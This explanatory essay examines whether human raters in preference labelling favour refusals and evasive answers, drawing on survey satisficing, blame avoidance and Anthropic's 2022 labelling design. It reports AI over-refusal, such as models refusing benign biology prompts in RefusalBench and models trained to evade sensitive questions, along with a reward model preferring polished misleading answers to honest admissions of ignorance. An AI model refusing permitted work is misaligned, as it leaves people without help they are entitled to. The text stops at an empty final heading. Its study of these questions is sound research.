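# Do human raters favour refusals and evasive answers? Effort, blame and task design in preference labelling

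## How preference labels are collected and what counts as a non-answer

In preference labelling, people compare language models' responses to train and test the models. A rater reads a prompt and two or more responses, then records which response is better, or by how much, as a preference label. Some raters are contractors or crowdworkers, and others are ordinary users who pick between two replies. The labels shape how readily a model answers, hedges or refuses. If raters favour refusals and evasive answers for poor reasons, a model trained on their labels will learn to favour them too.

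Teaching machines through comparisons is an older idea than chatbots. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces it to two groups who in 2011 independently proposed inferring a machine's goal from comparisons between behaviours, instead of having an engineer write a numerical reward. Writing a reward is even harder for language models. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply, but most people can say which of two replies they prefer. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

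### From a prompt to a trained model

Developers start with a model they have already trained on worked examples to answer questions. They give it a large set of prompts and have it write two or more responses to each. Because the model picks its words partly at random, it can answer a prompt fully in one response and refuse in the next. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025; current edition November 2026) reports that preference labels help most when the responses come from the model being trained or a closely related one.

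An early Anthropic system had raters compare two responses on an eight-point scale, from strongly preferring A to strongly preferring B. The scale had no midpoint, so raters had to favour one response. Other scales have five points, with a tie in the middle. Anthropic trained on which response raters preferred but not how strongly they preferred it, which Lambert says is common. Raters get long instructions on what to value and how to treat awkward cases. Many developers buy labels from outside firms. A smaller contract of about $500,000 might provide weekly batches for six weeks, and buyers expect to discard much of the early batches.

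A response wins if the rater prefers it to the alternative on the screen, even if it is not good. A refusal can therefore fairly win against an answer that is wrong or dangerous.

Next, developers train a reward model, a second model that gives any response a single score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, where rA and rB are the scores of the two responses:

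P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If a refusal scores 1.4 and a full answer scores 1.0, the gap is 0.4, and the formula gives a probability of about 0.60 that a rater prefers the refusal. A gap of 2 would give 0.88. Adding 5 to both scores doesn't change the probability, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer the score gap from the labels. If raters pick the refusal in 60 of 100 such comparisons, the best-fitting gap is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. To find it, the training procedure computes a penalty for each label, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the winner. At a gap of 0.4, the penalty is 0.51 for a label favouring the refusal and 0.91 for one favouring the answer. The procedure adjusts the scores to make the total penalty over all labels as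 low as possible.

This arithmetic does not include a rater's reasons for choosing a response. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, treats the score as representing whatever aspects of a response the rater happened to use. One rater may pick a refusal after checking that the request breaks the rules, and another may give the same label because the refusal took four seconds to read.

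In the last step, the model writes responses to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose procedure later models followed, used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for this final stage. Because training favours whatever scores higher, a small difference in score can lead to a large difference in behaviour.

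### Five kinds of non-answer

A non-answer is a response that does not supply what the user asked for. The kinds of non-answer are easiest to tell apart by comparing responses to a single borderline prompt, one that sounds risky but may be legitimate. For example, "How can I open a locked car without the key?" could come from a driver who locked the keys inside or from a thief.

| Kind | Example reply | When it is the right response |
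|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." | The policy forbids the request, for instance because the user has said the car is a neighbour's. |
| Soft refusal | "That sounds stressful. I can't explain how to open it, since I can't tell who owns it, but a locksmith can once you show your papers." | The policy forbids the request, but the person may still need help or an explanation. |
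| Canned deflection | "Let's talk about something else. What other topics interest you?" | Seldom. A shop's assistant may steer back to its own subject, though it does better to say so. |
| Vague general reply | "Cars have many kinds of lock. Stay calm, avoid damage and consider all your options." | The user wanted an overview, or the policy permits general information and bars the details. |
| Admission of not knowing | "I don't know how the lock on your model works, so I can't say what would open it safely." | The model really lacks the knowledge, and a guess could do harm. |

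Deflections and vague replies are evasive answers because neither says plainly that the model is declining. They are also the hardest non-answers to count. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) classes a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information, and a count based on phrases such as "I can't" would miss such replies. Models also sometimes announce a refusal and then answer anyway, so *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies responses only by how far the model actually complied. Two coders applying this rule to a validation set of 100 responses agreed every time on whether the model had complied fully, partly or not at all.

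Studies also define "hard" and "soft" refusals differently. The table uses the definitions from *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI. In that study, a hard refusal is a brief apology and a statement of inability, while a soft refusal responds to the person's situation before declining, as with someone who asks about methods of self-harm. *SafeSwitch* (2025) instead distinguishes the two by whether the refusal gives its reasons and offers constructive suggestions. Refusal rates from different studies are therefore difficult to compare without checking what each one counted.

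### The lean as an error

Refusing is sometimes correct, so a rater who chooses a refusal has not necessarily made a mistake. Mu and colleagues assume that two written documents determine which type of response is correct. A content policy sorts requests into categories, and a behaviour policy assigns each category a hard refusal, a soft refusal or compliance. Some categories are borderline. For example, a user may ask the model to classify a hateful text without asking it to write a new one, and the policy can require the model to comply. A model that refuses a request the policy requires it to meet is over-refusing.

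The lean is the corresponding error among raters: choosing the non-answer more often than careful, well-informed judges would. Suppose such judges would pick the non-answer in 30 of 100 comparisons between an answer and a non-answer. Raters who pick it 45 times have a lean of 15 percentage points. Raters who pick it 30 times, but on partly different prompts, make mistakes without leaning. Raters who pick it 20 times err in the opposite direction, towards answers that the model should not have given.

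Measuring whether raters are biased towards refusals requires a careful judgement of which response is better, and careful people can disagree on borderline prompts. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, observe that many ambiguous prompts have both a harmful and a harmless reading. In the locked-car example, the size of any measured bias depends partly on how likely the judges think it is that the user is a thief. A high share of refusals among the winning responses is not evidence of bias until someone has decided what the right share would be.

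A model's "I don't know" is easily confused with a rater's. The model's is a response that the rater judges like any other, while the rater's means they can't tell which response is better. A rater may firmly prefer a non-answer, such as an honest "I don't know how that lock works", to confident but wrong instructions. The same rater may have no idea which of two detailed, conflicting accounts of car locks is right, but if the scale has no midpoint, they have to choose one anyway.

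A tie is different, because it means the rater compared the responses and found them equal. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes a way to record a tie as a third outcome, alongside a win for either response. Even with this third outcome, a rater who could not judge the pair has no accurate way to record that unless the form includes a no-opinion option such as "unsure" or "skip".

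### Where human labels still matter in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of training signal. In mathematics and coding, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a program can often check the result against a known solution. A refusal to solve an equation fails this check, without a rater whose bias could affect the result.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) names preferences and rubrics as the two dominant kinds of supervision for open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of criteria for a response, and a language model usually does the marking. Lambert gives the example of a museum curator who wants five obscure artifacts for an exhibition. The first criterion is that the response names exactly five, so a vague reply about the wonders of the ancient world would fail it. A rubric can still reward caution, but then its author has written that into the criteria, where others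 can read it and object.

Language models also stand in for human raters in plain comparisons, mostly because they are cheaper. Lambert puts the cost of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and the cost of a model's judgement at less than a cent. Academic studies find that model labels work about as well as human ones. The leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and they have not made public how they mix the two. People also write the benchmarks and reference labels that developers use to check automatic graders. Mu and colleagues, for example, labelled 518 responses by hand to tune the instructions for their grader. People also still judge models directly on Arena, a public evaluation website where visitors compare anonymous responses from two models and may declare a tie.

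Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model-generated labels are consistent but biased. If human raters shared a preference for refusals, that would be an exception, because collecting more labels would average out their random errors but not the preference.

### Over-refusal in released models

Over-refusal became a familiar complaint in 2023, when chat models declined to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. Lambert thinks over-refusal has since become less prominent. It was still evident in at least one field in May 2026, when *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on biological research prompts.

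The 141 prompts form 47 sets of three that share a task and differ only in the biological target. In one set, the user wants a protein that binds tightly to a target. The benign version names a human protein, the borderline version a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. Each model answered every prompt five times, and a panel of three other language models sorted the responses. The strict refusal rate counts direct refusals and replies that deflect or swap in a different task.

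| Prompt tier | Strict refusals, all models | Kimi K2.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 20.0% | 91.5% | 76.6% | 57.9% | 3.0% |
| Borderline | 33.6% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 51.9% | 54.0% |
| Dual-use | 41.8% | 95.3% | 100.0% | 87.7% | 81.7% |

The benign row shows over-refusal because its prompts concern ordinary human proteins with no security flag. Refusal rates varied widely around the average. Thirteen of the 19 models refused at most 6% of benign prompts, and across all tiers the rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. A low rate isn't necessarily good, since Llama also declined only once in 75 attempts on a separate set of 15 prompts that any model ought to refuse. Grok 4.20 declined every time on that set and still answered nearly all the benign prompts, so a model can refuse what it should without refusing many benign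 requests.

These figures describe products, and raters are only one influence on a product. In 99.8% of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, the stated reason was safety policy. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign of a filter working from a few templates, and they attribute the company's high refusal rate to its whole service, which may include filtering outside the model. The test shows that over-refusal persisted in May 2026, but it cannot show whether preference labels caused any particular refusal.

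### Three views of what raters do

One view is that non-answers take raters less work to judge and expose them to less blame. A two-line refusal takes seconds to check. A page of instructions may hide an error or something harmful, and a tired rater may satisfice, or settle for a good-enough choice. Another view is that raters' choices depend on what developers ask them to judge. Raters told to pick the less harmful response will often pick the refusal, and raters with vague instructions must rely on their own sense of what is proper. In a similar case reported by Mu and colleagues, some raters judging replies about self-harm favoured those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is no use to someone in another country. The contrary view is that people dislike non-answers and mark them down, in which case over-refusal must come mainly from written policies, filters or automatic graders.

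The three views lead to different predictions. If raters choose non-answers to save effort, they should do so more often as the competing answer gets longer and harder to verify. If their choice depends on how the labelling question is worded, the same raters should choose differently when the wording changes and the responses stay the same. If people simply prefer answers, raters asked a neutral question should choose an answer over a refusal of a legitimate request, even late in a long shift.

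## The view that non-answers cost raters less work and less blame

Judging a response takes time, and a rater whose mistake is noticed by a reviewer may be warned or lose the work. The best reason to expect raters to favour refusals and evasive answers is that a two-line refusal seems quick to judge and unlikely to get them blamed. The reasoning about effort comes from survey research, and the reasoning about blame comes from experiments on how people choose when they may have to justify themselves.

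### Satisficing in surveys

Answering a survey takes a lot of effort, and respondents get little in return. Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *Satisficing*, give the examples of counting last year's visits to the doctor and rating the ups and downs of a life on a single scale. Many people make the effort for a while and then grow tired or bored. Krosnick and Alwin proposed that such people satisfice, or settle for a good-enough answer, a term they took from the economist Herbert Simon.

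Krosnick developed the idea into a full theory in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys* (1991). A person answering carefully goes through four stages. They work out what the question means, search their memory for relevant information, combine it into a single judgement, and match that judgement to one of the options. In weak satisficing, they go through all four stages but cut them short, for instance by ending the search at the first relevant memory. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgement and pick an option that looks defensible from the wording alone.

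Both kinds become more likely when the question is difficult, when the person has little ability for the task, and when motivation is low. Ability includes practice at thinking about the topic, and motivation includes fatigue as well as interest. Survey researchers often write the relation as a ratio:

chance of satisficing ∝ difficulty / (ability × motivation)

These quantities have no common units, so the ratio is closer to a memory aid than a law. It does express the idea that the factors compound, so a hard question harms answers most when the person answering is both unpractised and bored.

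The evidence for the three factors is uneven. Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues tested difficulty by analysing 548 experiments in Gallup polls that varied the order of the answer options. The order changed answers most often when the question and options were hard to understand. Krosnick and Alwin tested ability and motivation using the 1980 General Social Survey, a face-to-face survey of American adults. About a third of the sample rated 13 qualities in a child, such as honesty and good manners, from "extremely important" to "not important at all". Almost 10% gave all 13 the same rating, and another 10.9% did so for all but one or two. People with more education varied their ratings more (a correlation of 0.25), which fits the claim about ability. But parents, who presumably care more about the topic, varied theirs no more than people without children.

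These lazy ratings also biased the results, because the satisficers had mostly taken the same shortcut of marking everything as highly important. When earlier studies had people rank the qualities, those who valued independence in a child tended to put less weight on obedience. This trade-off almost vanished in the full set of ratings, with a correlation of −0.12. As Krosnick and Alwin removed the people who had rated most qualities alike, the correlation strengthened to as much as −0.47. If raters of language models share a shortcut, it could distort preference labels in the same way.

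### A long answer beside a two-line refusal

Suppose a user asks which painkillers are safe to take with a blood-pressure medicine. One response covers a dozen drugs in 480 words. The other reads "I can't give medical advice. Please ask a pharmacist."

A careful rater first works out what the user wants and whether the policy allows the model to supply it. The rater then checks the relevant facts, which here means a dozen claims about drugs, weighs the accuracy, clarity and risk of both responses, and marks the scale. At 240 words a minute, the long answer takes two minutes to read before any checking, while the refusal takes a couple of seconds and contains no medical claims to check.

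Weak satisficing could easily favour the refusal in this pair. A rater who reads all of the refusal but skims the answer has several doubts, all of them about the answer. Other non-answers share only part of this advantage. An admission of not knowing is as quick to read as a refusal. A vague general reply may take as long to read as a real answer, but the rater has little to verify and so little to get wrong.

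The shortcuts that Krosnick lists do not all favour the refusal, however.

| Shortcut in surveys | Equivalent in preference labelling | Response that gains |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the first option that seems reasonable | Stopping at the first response that looks acceptable | The one on top, or the one that takes least reading to accept |
| Agreeing with an assertion | Saying yes when the form asks whether a response is harmful, or whether it is helpful | Depends on the wording |
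| Endorsing the status quo | Backing the response that leaves things as they are | Usually the refusal |
| Failing to differentiate | Giving both responses nearly the same score | Neither |
| Saying "don't know" | Skipping the pair, if the form allows it | Neither |
| Choosing at random | Clicking on either response | Each wins about half the time |

Only the status quo shortcut would clearly lead a rater to choose the refusal, and it applies least well to labelling, because in surveys it means preferring existing arrangements to social change. A rater can also save effort by approving the long answer because its length and headings suggest thorough work, which takes no more reading than approving the refusal.

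A refusal also takes less time to read than to judge. Whether it is the better response depends partly on the other one, so a conscientious rater still has to read the long answer. The refusal saves effort only for a rater willing to approve it for being polite and harmless, without comparing the two.

### Rating work against the clock

Commercial rating work often combines the conditions that Krosnick's theory associates with satisficing. In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026) describes doing online AI training work that included reviewing the output of generative models. The tasks were timed, and software calculated his performance from how long he took. If he went over the limit, the system could give the task to someone else. He calls fixed time limits on work that needs accuracy "a crazy reverse incentive".

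Workers at GlobalLogic, a firm that supplies raters to Google, gave similar accounts. The Christian Science Monitor's *These English PhDs helped train Google’s AI bot* (2024) quotes written testimony from a worker on Google's Gemini model, cosigned by seven others, about completing close to "a thousand tasks a day", or about 29 seconds per task in an eight-hour day. An anthropologist told the newspaper that she and a team of four handled 12,000 queries in four days. If the five of them shared the queries equally and worked eight-hour days, each had 48 seconds per query. That is too little time to read a 480-word answer carefully, let alone check it.

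In 2023, Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* relayed a Bloomberg report that raters of Bard, Gemini's predecessor, sometimes had as little as three minutes for a task. Their guidelines also did not require a "rigorous fact check". This weakens the argument that raters favour refusals to save effort, because a rater who may approve an answer without verifying it saves less work by choosing a refusal.

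Rules on skipping prompts affect whether raters are able to judge the answers they see. Google's raters could once skip a prompt if they lacked essential expertise, for example in coding or mathematics. In December 2024, Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* summarised a TechCrunch report that the company had withdrawn this permission. According to Android Authority, the new guidelines told raters to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand". In the painkiller comparison, a rater without medical training understands all of the refusal and perhaps a third of the answer. The no-skip rule could therefore add to a preference for refusals even among raters who have plenty of time. Google replied that the ratings do not directly change its algorithms and are used in aggregate to measure how well its systems work. If so, any such preference would distort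 Google's assessment of its model before it affected the model itself.

Pay and job security affect raters' motivation. Fraizer (2025), in *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union*, reports starting pay of $16 an hour for generalist raters at GlobalLogic, where some people learned they had lost their jobs when their logins stopped working. The firm expected its content moderators to reach 97% accuracy while forbidding them to ask one another too many questions. That target gives moderators a strong reason to choose whatever a reviewer is least likely to dispute, but it would encourage excess caution only if reviewers noticed missed harms more often than false alarms. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, lists time pressure, unclear evaluation metrics and loss of access to work among American data workers' complaints.

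Agencies do look for some shortcuts. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for having AI do their work. Tech Times' *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) describes how agencies managing more than 10,000 contractors audit for this. The internal rules also forbid the writing assistant Grammarly and tools for detecting AI text, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work* (2026). These dismissals are good evidence that some raters save effort when they can. They also suggest that pasting AI text is riskier than hastily choosing a refusal, because pasted text leaves evidence, while a hasty choice looks the same as a considered one.

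Much of this testimony comes from people in dispute with their employers, and many of the tasks did not involve comparing two responses. Satisficing is likely, given these reports, but none of them describes raters choosing refusals because of it.

### Why a needless refusal is the safer mistake

Time pressure can explain why a rater doesn't read an answer. The rater still has to approve something, and blame may decide what.

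Suppose a rater approves an answer that turns out to contain instructions for making a poison. A reviewer who opens the file can point to the paragraph. If the rater instead approves a refusal of a harmless chemistry question, the mistake is harder to find because the refusal is polite and contains no false statement. The reviewer has to read the rejected answer, check it, and decide that the request was legitimate. A reviewer in a hurry may skip this work, as the rater did.

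Checking raters against one another may not help. If seven in ten raters choose the refusal in a given pair, a rater who also chooses it will match a randomly chosen colleague 70% of the time, while one who reads both responses and rightly chooses the answer will match only 30% of the time. A firm that measures quality by agreement would score the careful rater lower, and the others would learn to guess the popular choice.

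This argument draws on omission bias, people's tendency to condemn harm caused by an action more than equal harm caused by a failure to act. In *Omission and Commission in Judgment and Choice*, Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) described a tennis player who knows that his opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing, and in another he keeps quiet while the opponent orders it. Many participants thought the recommendation was morally worse, although the intention and the outcome were the same.

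Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to Vaccinate*, found the same pattern in decisions about risk. They asked participants to imagine a disease that would kill 10 in 10,000 unvaccinated children, and a vaccine that could also kill some children. Many participants would accept the vaccine only if it killed well under 10 per 10,000. They preferred more deaths from the disease to fewer deaths that they had caused by vaccinating.

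A refusal resembles an omission. If the model refuses to answer a question about painkillers and the user then takes a bad combination, nothing the model wrote led to it. The parallel is imperfect because the rater acts either way, by choosing one of the responses. Omission bias would therefore lead raters to favour refusals only if they think about what the model did, or about what a reviewer would say it did.

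Accountability can make people more inclined towards inaction. Tetlock and Boettger (1994), in *Accountability Amplifies the Status Quo Effect When Change Creates Victims*, asked people to decide about a drug that would help many patients but kill a few through side effects. Participants who expected to justify their decision favoured the status quo more strongly and tried harder to postpone the choice or hand it to someone else. A rater who may not skip a prompt can do neither, and approving a refusal is about as close as the form allows.

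Researchers have also found people protecting themselves at work. For *C.Y.A.*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2019) surveyed 950 managers in a public administration about defensive decisions, which protect the decision-maker but are worse for the organisation. On average, the managers classed about a quarter of their most important recent decisions as defensive. For *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*, Studdert and colleagues (2005) surveyed 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties with a high risk of lawsuits. About 42% had recently restricted their practice, for example by giving up procedures prone to complications or avoiding patients with complex problems.

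But the doctors' most common defensive habit was to order tests and referrals that the patient did not need. Patients rarely sue over an unnecessary scan. People who fear blame tend to choose whatever a later critic will find hardest to attack, and sometimes that means doing more. If a rating firm punished raters for favouring unhelpful answers, choosing the full answer could become the defensive option.

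Accountability can also make people think harder, depending on the kind. *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed the experiments and concluded that people reason more carefully and self-critically when they know in advance that they will answer to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know, and who cares about accuracy and how they reached the decision. When they can guess what the audience wants, they often just supply it. A rater who believes the client fears harmful answers above all is in this position.

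### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how work and blame interact. A rater glances at a long answer beside a refusal and, without having read the answer, thinks there is an 80% chance that it is the better response. Approving the wrong response costs the rater $2 if a reviewer catches it. Reviewers catch 10% of wrongly approved answers and 1% of wrongly approved refusals. Reading the answer takes two minutes, and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour.

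- Approving the answer unread is a mistake with probability 0.2, so its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.10 × $2 = 4 cents.
- Approving the refusal unread is a mistake with probability 0.8, so its expected cost is 0.8 × 0.01 × $2 = 1.6 cents.
- Reading the answer costs 2/60 × $15 = 50 cents.

A rater who cares only about minimising work and blame approves the refusal without reading, even if they believe the answer is probably better. The table shows how the choice changes with the chance that a reviewer catches each mistake.

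| Reviewers catch a wrongly approved answer | Reviewers catch a wrongly approved refusal | Cost of approving the answer unread | Cost of approving the refusal unread | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 4 cents | 1.6 cents | Refusal, unread |
| 10% | 2.5% | 4 cents | 4 cents | Either, unread |
| 10% | 10% | 4 cents | 16 cents | Answer, unread |
| 100% | 100% | 40 cents | 160 cents | Answer, unread |

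If reviewers were equally likely to catch mistakes about refusals and answers, the rater would choose the answer instead of the refusal, but still wouldn't read it. Even if reviewers caught every mistake, approving the answer unread would cost the rater 40 cents, which is less than the 50 cents it costs to read it.

The general rule is short. Write p for the probability that the answer is better, dA for the chance that reviewers catch a wrongly approved answer, and dR for the chance that they catch a wrongly approved refusal. An unread refusal is the cheaper choice whenever

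p < dA / (dA + dR)

If wrongly approved answers are detected 10% of the time and wrongly approved refusals 1% of the time, the threshold is 0.10/0.11, or about 0.91, so even a rater who is 90% sure that the answer is better would approve the refusal. With equal detection rates, the threshold falls to 0.5, and the rater approves whichever response is more likely to be better.

Across 100 pairs like this one, careful judges would choose the refusal about 20 times. When detection is unequal, the rater chooses it all 100 times, about 80 percentage points more often than careful judges would. The same rater never chooses it when detection is equal, which is about 20 points too seldom. The rater is satisficing to the same degree in both cases.

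The size of the penalty doesn't appear in the rule because it multiplies both sides and cancels out. A larger penalty does make reading more attractive, however. At detection rates of 10% and 1%, reading becomes the cheapest choice once the penalty passes $62.50. Losing access to the work could easily cost a rater more than that, so a rater who fears dismissal may read everything. A 30-second time limit removes that option. The rater must then choose between two unread responses, and at these detection rates the refusal is cheaper whatever the penalty. Combining strict penalties with strict time limits is therefore worse than using either alone.

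Real raters are less calculating than this view assumes. Many want to do the job well, few could estimate a detection rate, and those who read the responses can't always tell which is better. Time spent reading also reduces raters' earnings if they are paid per task, but not if they are paid by the hour with no quota.

### What gives the shortcut its direction

In the example, whether the rater reads the responses depends on how much effort reading takes, and a rater who doesn't read them chooses based on the difference in the chance of detection. Krosnick, Narayan and Smith reached a similar conclusion about surveys in 1996, finding that people take shortcuts when answering and that cues in the question guide which shortcuts they take. In rating work, those cues could come from the audit, the instructions or the screen layout.

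Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how layout affects a related task. They recruited 917 crowdworkers to mark tweets as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and assigned each person at random to one of five layouts. The same 3,000 tweets appeared in all five. The layout that put everything on one screen needed the fewest clicks and produced the lowest share of both labels. The share for hate speech was 26.8%, against 28.2% to 33.5% in the other layouts, and the share for offensive language was 51.6%, against 54.4% to 59.0%.

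Raters flagged harmful content less often with the easiest layout, so saving effort does not always push people towards caution. Fatigue may also have reduced flagging. Crowdworkers who judged offensiveness in their first batch found 59.0% of tweets offensive, compared with 54.4% for those who had already judged a batch for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suggest tiredness as a possible reason for poorer labels in the second batch.

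The direction of this difference also varies between experiments. In an earlier experiment by Beck and colleagues (2022), which Kern and colleagues describe, raters applied the offensive-language label more often on the single screen (40.0%) than in the split layouts (35.4% and 33.8%). Labelling tweets is also quite different from comparing a refusal with an answer. Still, these results make it hard to argue that effort alone makes raters favour the cautious choice.

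The wish to avoid blame could also explain why some raters in the experiment by Mu and colleagues favoured replies that gave an American suicide hotline number. The number is easy to spot and is a sign of a responsible reply, and the rater is unlikely to be the person who calls it from another country and can't get through.

Mu and colleagues attribute this to vague instructions instead, and an American rater may have pictured an American user. The case is also not a clear example of raters favouring non-answers, because a reply to someone in distress can include a hotline number whether or not it refuses anything. It does show how much work a shared habit can create, since correcting one often means relabelling old data or collecting new data.

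### Predictions

This view can be tested by varying effort and blame separately. The experiments below would hold the quality of both responses fixed and change one feature of the task at a time.

| Change to the task | What raters should do if the view is right |
|---|---|
| Lengthen the competing answer without changing its accuracy | Read less of it and approve more refusals, as long as reviewers mainly catch harmful answers |
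| Pad the refusal to the length of the answer | Approve fewer refusals if short length was the attraction, and about as many if safety from blame was |
| Remove the timer and pay for reading time | Read more and move closer to the judgement of careful experts |
| Assign raters who know the subject | Approve fewer needless refusals, most of all on technical prompts |
| Audit approved refusals as strictly as approved answers | Approve fewer refusals, even if reading time stays the same |
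| Replace a borderline prompt with a plainly harmless one | Lean less, since an answer about baking bread is unlikely to get anyone into trouble |

The change to audits is the most informative of these changes. If raters approve fewer refusals after it but read no more of the answers, then concern about blame was leading them to choose refusals when they took shortcuts. If they read more and change their choices only on the pairs they read, effort explains more of their preference for refusals.

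Reading times from ordinary rating work can't show whether raters approve refusals to save effort, because raters should approve a refusal quickly when the request is obviously forbidden. A test needs many pairs in which well-informed judges have already preferred the answer to the refusal. If raters with ample time, relevant knowledge and equal penalties for wrongly favouring a refusal or an answer still approved needless refusals as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the view.

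## The view that the question put to raters produces the lean

On this view, over-refusal comes from the design of the task, and more diligent raters would not prevent it. When asked which of two responses is less harmful, a careful rater with no reviewer to fear will often pick "I can't answer that", because it contains nothing harmful. That is a correct answer to the question, but such labels can train a model to refuse if the developer treats them as judgements of which response was better overall.

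The main evidence comes from two projects at Anthropic in 2022 and one at OpenAI in 2024. In all three, developers found that a model trained on human labels refused too much, and they published what they thought was the cause. They did not set out to test the wording of the question put to raters, so other explanations remain possible.

### Anthropic, April 2022: marking the more harmful reply

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers mostly let raters decide what the two words meant, hoping that many people's intuitions would produce varied data.

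For the helpfulness data, raters asked the model for advice or help with a task. After each message they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from that reply. For the harmlessness data, raters red-teamed the model, which means they tried to provoke it into harmful behaviour, such as helping to plan a bank robbery. They again saw two replies but chose the more harmful one, and the conversation continued from that reply. The developers counted the reply that raters had not chosen as the better one.

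There were sensible reasons to ask raters to pick the more harmful reply. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, explain that showing two replies gave raters twice as many chances to find harmful behaviour, and that each choice also produced a labelled pair for training. Bai and colleagues report in a footnote that, in early versions of the experiment, some raters found it confusing to pick the least harmful reply while trying to provoke a harmful one, and made errors.

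The base set contained 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, about four per conversation. Later rounds, which used improved models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons but only 2,000 for harmlessness. Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons were therefore between replies from the project's first and weakest model.

The developers also discarded every comparison in which the rater had marked the weakest preference, so the data contained no ties.

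### What the labels left out

Suppose a rater asks how to steal from a grocery shop. The table shows what a model could learn from four possible pairs of replies if the rater always answers the question put to raters accurately.

| Reply A | Reply B | More harmful reply | What a model could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoplifting tips | "I can't answer that." | A | Refusing is better than helping a thief |
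| Shoplifting tips | A string of random symbols | A | Nonsense is better than helping a thief |
| Detailed tips | Vague tips | A | Vague help is better than detailed help |
| "I can't answer that." | An explanation of the harm theft does, with advice on finding a food bank | Neither, or only slightly | Probably nothing, because the developers discard weak preferences |

Only the last pair compares a canned refusal with a thoughtful one, and the question works worst for that pair. Both replies are harmless, so a rater has little reason to prefer either. If anything, the longer reply gives the rater more to object to.

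Bai and colleagues had hoped for a "hostage negotiator", a model that would explain why a request was harmful and perhaps try to talk the person out of it. A model could learn from their data what to avoid, but the data contained almost no examples of a skilled reply to a harmful request. Each conversation also continued from the more harmful reply, which made the problem worse because raters were comparing later replies in conversations that had already turned harmful.

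The question also works badly for harmless requests, which some raters sent. One rater asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. Refusing to answer does no harm, so a refusal can tie with or beat a real answer but can't lose to one.

The helpfulness raters had better guidance on non-answers. Their instructions gave the example of a user asking for the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which the model could not look up. Inventing an exact price was a terrible reply. Saying "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" was good, but a rough estimate with a warning about its limits was better. A rater who had read this example knew that a non-answer could be acceptable and still be worse than another reply.

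### What the April models did

Earlier in the project, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive question, recommending therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had optimised too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" was probably enough to earn a very good harmlessness score. A model could learn to give that reply just by learning to recognise harmful requests, whereas being helpful takes many more skills.

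The reward model's scores favoured evasion even before any reinforcement learning. Ganguli and colleagues had a model write 16 replies to each message, scored them with a reward model trained on the labels, and kept the two it scored as least harmful. Raters found this system harder to provoke than any other in the study, but it tended to stay harmless by being evasive.

Bai and colleagues also tested how far the two kinds of label conflicted. They trained reward models on mixtures ranging from all helpfulness labels to all harmlessness labels, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Chance alone would predict the raters' choice about half the time, but a model trained on only one kind of label did much worse than that at predicting the other. It usually gave the higher score to the reply that the other raters had rejected.

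This is good evidence that labels depend on the task, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the question put to raters, because the prompts also differed. One set came from people seeking help and the other from people trying to elicit harmful responses. The conflict between the two kinds of label was also partly avoidable. Large reward models trained on both learned to predict both fairly well, apparently by first identifying the type of conversation.

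On a separate set of test comparisons, however, the reward model's most confident mistakes were to prefer a polished but misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. In the worst of them, it strongly favoured an inaccurate account of American presidential elections over a reply that apologised for not knowing. Anthropic's researchers had written both replies, so the replies may have been unlike anything in the training data. Still, a general preference for non-answers among the raters would not explain this mistake.

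### An audit of the winning replies

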